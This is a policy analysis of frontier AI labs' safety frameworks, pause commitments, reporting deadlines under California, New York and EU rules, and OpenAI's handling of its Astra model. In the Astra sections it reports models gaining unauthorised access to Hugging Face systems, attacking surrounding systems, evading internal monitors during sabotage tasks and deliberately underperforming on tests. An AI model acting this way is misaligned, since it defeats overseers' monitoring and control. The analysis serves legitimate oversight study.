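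The gap between the recommended security and Anthropic's own plan is much wider for automated AI research. The recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require roughly the fourth security level on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish what it finds. Anthropic could carry out this entire plan and continue training without reaching the recommended security.

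Appendix A of the current policy describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour changes what Anthropic must do. Anthropic promises to delay in only two of them. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
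| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

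The first promise applies only while the company has a significant lead, and pausing shrinks that lead. Suppose Larkfield is five months ahead and considers a lead of under two months insignificant. If it stops while its rivals keep their pace, the promise binds it for three months. After that, it may continue with whatever safeguards it has. Anthropic may rarely have a significant lead, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

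The second promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single competitor with weak safeguards releases Anthropic from it. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, the situation that worried Anthropic when it changed the policy. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

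In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it may pause even where none of the scenarios applies. It says it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer, but this doesn't oblige it to stop.

When a Risk Report relies on marginal risk, Anthropic does not specify whether it must withdraw models that customers already use while the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust consider the report.

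### Is it better to promise a pause?

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused to add safeguards while others trained and released models without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The paused company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

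Holden Karnofsky defends the new policy by arguing that Risk Reports are more likely to be honest if they don't block anything. This reasoning has little to do with competitors. It is also an argument against the old commitment, under which a finding of inadequate safeguards could have stopped training as well as a launch.

Critics answer that Anthropic also influences how fast its competitors move. Amodei calls the company's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and other companies copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which leads others to race too. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. Amodei partly agrees, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30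 November 2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also thinks the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic must not fall behind.

The collective-action argument is strongest for misuse, because withholding Anthropic's model does little good if a terrorist can get the same help from a competitor's. The argument is weaker for sabotage inside the company, because a pause would remove the danger from Anthropic's own model whatever other developers did. Karnofsky's point about honesty is persuasive in both cases, but a company could also make honest conclusions more likely by having outsiders do the assessment.

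Anthropic could have kept its old rule and added an exception for a reckless competitor, as OpenAI did. Instead, it gave up that stronger default before the problem it feared had occurred. When a company lacks evidence about its rivals, OpenAI's framework leaves the usual safeguards in force, while under Anthropic's, usually neither promise to delay applies, so work may continue.

### What Google DeepMind must hold back

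Google DeepMind does not have to stop training a model while its governance function considers the safety case, because the approvals in version 3.1 of its framework cover only external release and some high-risk internal uses.

Other internal work may continue. If a model crossed the level for cyberattacks, for example, Google's engineers could use it for ordinary programming while colleagues wrote the safety case. This seems reasonable when the danger is misuse by criminals, since most of them are outside the company. The arrangement offers less protection against theft of the model or against the model escaping a test environment, either of which could happen before anyone submits a safety case.

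Google's rule puts commercial pressure on the reviewers to finish, because the company cannot sell the model until they do. The reviewers face no similar pressure during training.

### Waiting periods for research

Under these defaults, use stops until somebody decides, so a quick decision ends the interruption. A waiting period, by contrast, lasts its full length even if everyone agrees on the first day that the model is safe. A fixed waiting period can also end before anyone has enough evidence to decide.

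Amodei announced in his November essay that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work during the wait, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment rather than a permanent commitment.

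One of METR's evaluations takes about fourteen days if little goes wrong. The fourteen-day wait is therefore useful, since testers could learn something about a model before it starts to influence its successor, but it leaves almost no time to repeat a test or argue about the result.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. He aims to stop AI models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding.

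Two analyses estimate how much these waits would slow AI development. Both rely on a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not independent. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates for two earlier milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

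The total delay can be longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait recurs with every new model. It is still fairly short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. METR's trend suggests the size of this gap. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, those of the best models grow by about 9 per cent in 14 days and by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8 in 60 to 90 days.

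Lifland supports waiting periods but would make them longer. He thinks the 14-day experiment is also useful as practice. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

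### The other measures of 30 November

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wants the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no security incident prompted the delay.

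A third measure is a pause on public releases, which some coverage confused with the training delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's public release. But in the passage it quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it can improve its misuse classifiers, the automated systems that detect and block dangerous requests. He does not say how many weeks this pause will last. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also describes a pause in general release.

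| Measure | What stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier-advancing model to make future models more capable | The end of the 14 days |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model | January 2027 at the earliest, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers |
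| Limited internal deployment | Full internal use of one frontier model | Not specified; Anthropic limited its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls |

The release pause, as worded, does not cover models already on sale, and it does not stop training or internal use. It also seems to allow limited access for selected customers. Amodei separately mentions limited internal deployment as something Anthropic has done with one model.

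The six-week delay is a serious disadvantage in a close race, as Amodei points out, but it may do little to slow progress. Because other research continues, Lifland's model puts the median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. But that figure is a poor measure of what Anthropic says it wants from the delay, because six weeks of security work could make the next model much harder to steal even if its abilities arrive almost on schedule.

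Parekh reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following. This could shorten future pauses, because a decision depends on safeguards that staff have to build and test. CyberScoop reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access".

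These measures show that Anthropic is willing to stop some work even after dropping its old commitment. But the pauses are voluntary, and without that commitment Anthropic can end them when it likes. Amodei hopes to formalise the measures over time.

He also proposes that the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would resemble the rule Anthropic gave up in February but would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which fits the company's argument that it could not keep such a rule alone. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He thinks arguments over individual models will be unavoidable because risk assessment is so immature, though he agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous ones.

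The effect of an agency's power to block a model would depend on whether the company could proceed before the agency decided. If the company had to wait for permission, a slow review would delay the model. Training and internal use would continue throughout the review if the company only had to stop when the agency objected.

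## Which steps have a time limit and which have none

None of the three frameworks limits how long the company can take to make a decision about a worrying test result. The few time limits they contain apply mainly to a later step, when the company informs the public.

The table lists the steps of a case in order, from finding to publication. "None stated" means the company gives neither a number nor a word such as "promptly" for that step. OpenAI's column combines the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework.

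| Step | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, both frameworks | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding to determination | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Determination to recommendation | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Recommendation to decision | None stated | None stated, except an "immediate reaction" to urgent risks | None stated |
| Decision to board | "Promptly" | None stated | None stated |
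| Decision to public | Regular report every 3 to 6 months; 30 days from the determination for some internal models; at release for a significantly more capable model | "When a model launches" | None stated |

Only one of the fifteen cells contains a number, and eleven don't mention time. In the invented Larkfield case, the chief executive decided 32 days after the tests finished. A decision after 320 days would not have missed a deadline under any of these frameworks, though most of the default rules would have kept the model off the market until then.

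Some of the empty cells do not represent a separate wait. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge the risk assessment and approve the resulting plans in one step, so they could complete the steps in the first three rows in a single meeting. Google DeepMind does not name anyone who makes a recommendation. A company can also decide quickly without a rule requiring it to.

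A time limit would probably be easiest to set for the fourth row, because sending a finished decision to the board takes minutes. Google DeepMind assesses its framework at least once a year and promises that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review the assessment, but it does not promise to tell the board about decisions on particular models.

In the last row, only Anthropic sets a date for telling the public about a model that stays inside the company. OpenAI's column may change once it finishes rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

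### Deadlines set by law

Legislators have been readier to use numbers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify as critical safety incidents:

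- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

The first three kinds require actual harm. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would probably not have to report the theft under this rule. The fourth covers a warning sign, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities is not an incident, so Larkfield's finding of 2 March would not start the 15-day period.

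New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter limit for reporting incidents than California's 15 days. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul proposed matching California's limit, but legislators secured 72 hours in the version she signed in December 2025. That version also required a report when a company reasonably believed that an incident had occurred.

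New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026. Under the final text, the 72 hours run "from a determination", as quoted in Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The report goes to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger as California's.

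The shorter limit may not always produce the earlier report. Suppose both laws apply to Larkfield, and on 2 March its staff discover that a model has secretly switched off a monitoring system during ordinary work. After investigating, they determine on 16 March that this was a critical safety incident. California's limit runs from the discovery, so its report is due on 17 March, while New York's runs from the determination, so its report is due on 19 March. New York's deadline is the later one whenever the investigation takes more than 12 days.

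This result depends on how regulators read both laws. Larkfield might argue that it did not discover an *incident* until it had finished investigating, which would move California's deadline to 31 March. New York's deadline could fall in the first week of March if its 72 hours also run from a reasonable belief. A company has less room to postpone a report if the deadline runs from when it learns the facts rather than from when it reaches a conclusion about them.

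A regulator may also find it hard to tell when the reporting period began. California's reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the date on which the company discovered the incident or determined that it qualified. A company could therefore fill in all four items without revealing that its report was late, although regulators could ask for those dates separately.

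The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act, sets four specific deadlines for the first report, depending on the harm. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The company must send the report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities.

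The European limits are two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so a company would have to report it to the AI Office within five days, whereas in California it might go unreported until someone was hurt. The company must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. California lets a company amend its first report but requires no follow-up.

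The table includes the legal deadlines for routine reports as well as those for incidents.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Limit | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, incident | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, incident | A determination, according to the final text | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
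| California and New York, imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident and the danger it poses | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU code, serious incident | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| California and New York, risks from internal use | The previous summary | Three months; California also accepts another reasonable schedule | The same two state offices |
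| California, new or substantially modified model | Release to third parties | Before or at release | The public |
| California, material change to a framework | The change | 30 days | The public |

Anthropic's rule is stricter than the last of these, because the company promises to share a new version of its policy by the date it takes effect.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who saw a company's internal records might be able to reconstruct how long a decision took, which outsiders usually cannot do.

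### Do these laws time the decision itself?

The legal deadlines suggest that lawmakers limit how long companies can take to report to governments but let companies choose how long to spend on decisions. The text of California's SB 53 largely supports this. It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The legislature therefore clearly considered these internal decisions, but it set no time limit for the review. Its stated reason for requiring timely incident reports is that they help public authorities monitor, assess and respond to threats.

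A large developer must also publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, and their results, before or when it releases a new model. If Larkfield released its model on 3 April, the public could read this summary that day, 41 days before the board's risk committee considered the matter.

This duty affects the decision to release a model, because the company needs something to publish before it can go ahead. Much like Google DeepMind's "only after", it fixes the order of the steps but sets no time limit. Larkfield could spend a year on the assessment or finish it in an afternoon. The duty does not apply to internal use, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party.

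Companies must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, unless they have set another reasonable schedule. If Larkfield sent one on 1 March, the day before its tests finished, the next would be due on 1 June. Officials might then first read about a risk 91 days after the finding and 59 days after the chief executive's decision. Because the summary has to cover only risks from internal use, Larkfield might leave out the danger that customers would use the model to make a virus, and describe it only in the public summary at release.

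The quarterly summaries are confidential, and SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Companies may be more willing to describe a weakness that attackers could exploit if the report is kept secret, but outside researchers could not use these reports to compare how long different companies took.

California could already enforce a decision deadline if a company included one in the framework it publishes under SB 53. Large developers must comply with their published frameworks, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if they do not. If Larkfield's SB 53 framework required a decision within 21 days of a finding, its decision after 32 days would break state law as well as company policy. In the frameworks compared here, none of the three companies sets a decision deadline that the state could enforce.

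Whether a deadline is legally binding could depend on which document contains it. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the one that California's law requires, so a deadline that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework might remain a voluntary promise. The same could be true of a deadline in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic handles the Californian requirements in a separate compliance document.

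Reporting deadlines can also speed up a decision indirectly. A company with 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident needs staff who can quickly establish what happened and how serious it was, and a regulator who reads the report may well ask what the company has done since. This pressure is useful after an accident, but it does little when the process in a safety framework starts, as it usually does, with a test result that has not led to one.

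The hypothesis is mostly right, but it should also cover reports to the public. Lawmakers have set time limits for disclosure, and those in California require one disclosure no later than release. None of the legal deadlines in the table limits how long a company can take to make a decision about a capability finding.

SB 53's duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company trained an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the law would encourage it to report incidents but not require it to.

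### The longest wait before publication

Anthropic's policy contains enough numbers to calculate how long the public might wait to learn of a change. The latest Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, had to be complete only up to its coverage date of 15 July. If on 16 July the company had relaxed a safeguard described in an earlier report, the August report would not have had to include the change.

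Anthropic may include more recent information in a Risk Report but does not guarantee that this information is complete, so it could have left the change out of the August report. The policy generally allows Anthropic to disclose noteworthy changes to safeguards in a later Risk Report. The next one is due three to six months after the last, which means by 14 February 2027 at the latest. The wait would then be 213 days, or about seven months, with 29 days until the August report and another 184 until the next.

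The public could learn about a new internal model much sooner. If Anthropic began using one on 16 July and determined the same day that the model posed significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any the company had publicly analysed, it would have to publish an analysis by 15 August, 30 days later. If staff took 60 days to make that determination, the analysis would be due on 14 October, 90 days after the model entered use.

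The seven-month maximum wait applies only to changes that the next Risk Report must cover. That report has to include an internal model only if the model meets almost the same condition that starts the 30-day period, so a model that Anthropic had not yet judged to meet that condition could be missing from the February report as well.

To put these waits in proportion, the next table compares them with METR's 3.6-month doubling time for the time horizons of the best models.

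| Case, starting on 16 July 2026 | Latest publication date | Wait | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model, with a determination the same day | 15 August 2026 | 30 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Internal model, with a determination after 60 days | 14 October 2026 | 90 days | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| Other change, if the next Risk Report appears after three months | 14 November 2026 | 121 days | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
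| Other change, if the next Risk Report appears after six months | 14 February 2027 | 213 days | 1.9 | 3.8 times |

In the slowest case, the best models could handle tasks nearly four times as long by the time the public learned of the change. At the older doubling time of seven months, task length would have doubled once during the same wait. A reporting interval that was reasonable a few years ago can leave readers further behind today, even if the company meets every deadline.

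Anthropic could act much sooner than the seven months in this comparison. It might discover a problem with the relaxed safeguard on 17 July and restore the safeguard the next day, long before it had to publish anything. The comparison also does not show that the danger would grow 3.8 times, because a change in a safeguard could be harmless or very serious regardless of how time horizons changed.

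OpenAI has a similar interval for its most capable released models, deciding every six months whether to update their Model Reports. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Under the last exception, a report could be almost seven months old when the newer model comes out.

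The same calculation is impossible for a model that OpenAI or Google DeepMind uses only internally, because neither company's framework sets a deadline for disclosing it to the public. Californian officials may learn of the model sooner, within about 0.8 of a doubling, through the quarterly summaries under SB 53, but only if the company has assessed a catastrophic risk from that internal use.

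## OpenAI's Astra model, from first evidence to designation

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its rules for the Critical level to a model for the first time. It released Astra 28 days after first concluding that the model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's posts contain enough dates to reconstruct most of the sequence.

### The dates

The case began in July, when OpenAI models gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face during internal testing. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded with new security rules and pauses that later applied to Astra.

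| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the date marks | Days since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The Hugging Face incident | The event, to the nearest weekend | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the incident | Publication | 5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Publication | 5 |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out the Critical level for Astra | The decision | 16 |
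| 7 August | OpenAI announces this conclusion and a pause in some work on Astra | Publication | 1 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that its largest planned training run is on hold and that its framework will change | Publication; the hold had begun earlier | 11 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run | The event | 10 |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | Publication | 4 |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing Astra | The event | 2 |

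The July dates come from Tom's Hardware and the rest from OpenAI. OpenAI's own dates for the first conclusion differ by a day. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company reached the conclusion "last night", but on 18 August OpenAI dated it to 7 August.

The gap around the formal designation is more important. OpenAI announced on 1 September that it now believed Astra met the threshold, but did not say when it had decided this. The determination therefore came at most 26 days after the first conclusion on 6 August. The next table gives the number of days between any two of the main dates.

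| From | To 7 August | To 18 August | To 28 August | To 1 September | To 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July | 27 | 38 | 48 | 52 | 54 |
| 7 August | – | 11 | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| 18 August | – | – | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| 28 August | – | – | – | 4 | 6 |
| 1 September | – | – | – | – | 2 |

The 14 days from 18 August to 1 September separate two announcements, so they do not measure how long OpenAI took over any decision.

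OpenAI also released the model gradually. On 1 September it declined to give a time frame, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it gave the model, now named GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quotes the company as saying that paying ChatGPT users would follow "over the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that businesses got access first so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems.

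### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI based its first conclusion on expert judgement and several days of internal tests. It then gathered more evidence, which it describes in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the release.

Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in the model's training data. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, on which Astra's best success rate was 31.5 per cent.

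OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the real product's protections. The model needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. Its attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

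These attacks took about 53 hours in total out of the 26 days. Some of the remaining time may have gone to checks like the one in the browser test. If the experts had not checked the copy, OpenAI would have counted a success against an easier target than it had intended.

Outside evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

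These results left room to argue against the designation, since one definition of the Critical level refers to "many" well-defended systems and OpenAI's experts had described success against two. OpenAI took the cautious option and made the designation.

A firm finding on 6 August that Astra was Critical could have halted its development, but the designation on 1 September stopped no work that was still under way. OpenAI said in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI may simply have needed those weeks to collect the evidence, but anyone who wanted to avoid a halt would also have had a reason to delay the formal determination until the safeguards were ready.

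### What OpenAI paused and what continued

OpenAI paused several kinds of work at different times, and press reports did not always distinguish between the pauses. The two longest involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards.

| Work that OpenAI paused | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the July incident | Case by case, as each use met new security controls |
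| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra | After the incident, on an undisclosed date | After two weeks, and before 18 August |
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | Announced on 7 August | Case by case; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Undisclosed | 28 August |
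| Some smaller experimental training runs | Undisclosed | Still on hold on 1 September |

The two-week pause was over by 18 August, so it must have started by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August. The pause was therefore a response to the July incident, as OpenAI confirmed in September, and cannot count as the halt that the framework requires for a Critical model.

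The length of the hold on the large run is less clear. OpenAI said on 18 August that the run "remains on hold", and restarted it ten days later. The hold could have lasted up to 48 days if it began with the July incident. The company called the run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear how much training had taken place before the hold.

Other training continued throughout. OpenAI ran smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards before attempting the large run. Some work on Astra also continued where it met the new requirements. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research when it moved paused work into more secure systems.

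OpenAI lifted the hold on 28 August because its new safety and security requirements were in place. It had said earlier that it also wanted more evidence that its models were aligned. It did not publish how much evidence it needed or which results had been enough.

The large run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back delayed a possible successor but did not directly delay the version that customers received in September. Holding back the run went further than the narrowest reading of the halt clause, which covers only the model that crossed the threshold.

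### How the case compares with the written procedure

In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI attributed each conclusion to "we". It did not mention a recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a decision by leadership or a review by the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The system card adds that an internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch. This matches the written order of the steps, and the wording suggests that the SAG and leadership agreed. But OpenAI gave no date for either step, so outsiders cannot tell how long leadership took to respond to the SAG or whether it waited for the recommendation.

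The passage also covers only the launch. OpenAI did not say who chose which work to pause on 7 August or who approved the restart on 28 August. The restart may have been the more consequential decision for safety inside the company, because it allowed OpenAI to train a more capable version of a model it was about to designate as Critical.

The SAG probably also made the capability determination, but OpenAI's description of Astra's cyber abilities again uses "we" instead of naming the group. OpenAI did name the SAG when it added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the card on 22 September. The group had found enough evidence to recommend that both were below the Critical level.

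In July an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the SSC was overseeing the company's review of a related matter, the Hugging Face incident. The committee may also have discussed Astra, but the three posts contain no sign that it reviewed the model's designation or release.

#### Had OpenAI specified its standards in advance?

The halt clause applies until OpenAI has specified standards for the Critical level, and version 2 contains none. OpenAI defined stronger security requirements in the weeks after the July incident, so it was writing at least some of them while discovering what Astra could do.

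By 7 August OpenAI could list the main controls for Astra: isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of all work in which Astra acted as an agent. Eleven days later it described some of them in more detail, saying, for example, that a single breach should not be enough to give a model internet access. OpenAI therefore had requirements in place before it announced the designation, though probably not before the first worrying test results. It described them in blog posts, without a measurable standard for outsiders to check them against.

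#### Did the partial pause satisfy the halt clause?

The answer depends mainly on when the clause began to apply. It covers models that have reached the Critical level, and OpenAI announced only on 1 September that Astra had done so. If the company reached that conclusion around then, it had already specified its requirements, so the framework no longer required a halt. On this reading, the pauses in August went beyond what the clause required.

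A stricter reading would start from 6 August, because a company that cannot rule out a danger should arguably act as though it exists. On that reading, all development of Astra had to stop until the standards were ready. OpenAI instead let work that met the new requirements continue. This could still comply if those requirements already amounted to a Critical standard on 7 August, but OpenAI did not claim that they did.

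OpenAI probably followed the letter of its framework, which does not require a halt on suspicion alone. What OpenAI did in August fits the rule about extra safeguards for models forecast to reach the Critical level better than it fits the halt clause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the framework required it to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place. The company may have been referring to the rule about extra safeguards.

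OpenAI has not disclosed when it made the determination, and the published dates do not rule out that it had privately settled on the Critical level by 20 August, for example. If it had, the halt clause would have applied to the training of Astra that continued after that date, and the company would have needed its standards by then.

### OpenAI's account and its critics'

OpenAI presents the case as evidence that it will slow down when its safeguards are not good enough. It accepted delays to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its cyber abilities.

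OpenAI also publicly announced its first conclusion about Astra within a day, though it had no deadline to meet and no customer could use the model yet. After the July incident, by contrast, Tom's Hardware criticised the company for taking ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were responsible. Part of the difference may be that tracing an attack can take longer than reporting a test result. But Tom's Hardware also relays a report that the models appeared to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

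Fortune reported in July that AI executives were demanding more details of the incident, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions during the investigation. OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after its review.

The most damaging criticism concerns monitoring. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model involved in the incident because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. This weakens the escalation process at its first step, because the SAG can review only the evidence that reaches it, and staff may not look for evidence about a model they believe to be harmless.

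OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, including customers' use in most of its products. The company argues that the model itself is also safer. In a test informed by the July incident, models could attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra in none.

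The system card also gives reason not to rely too heavily on the monitors. When testers told Astra to hide what it was doing, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks. It could also deliberately score badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI stresses that this behaviour appeared mostly when testers asked for it, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor. This makes the release easier to defend, but the monitors may still work least well against a model that is trying to evade them.

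The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and it could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. It made no claim about whether Astra could evade monitors in practice. On 9 September, six days after the release began, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

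A longer review before release might have produced clearer answers, but it would also have delayed help that Astra could give security teams. OpenAI wanted them to have that help before attackers had similar tools. As a compromise, the company at first restricted the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. This limits misuse by customers but does less to reduce the risk that Astra will act against its instructions in ordinary work.

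### The announcement of a new framework

On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, partly to reflect the abilities of future models. Constantin and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) both called this a rewrite and reported OpenAI's view that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited its current systems.

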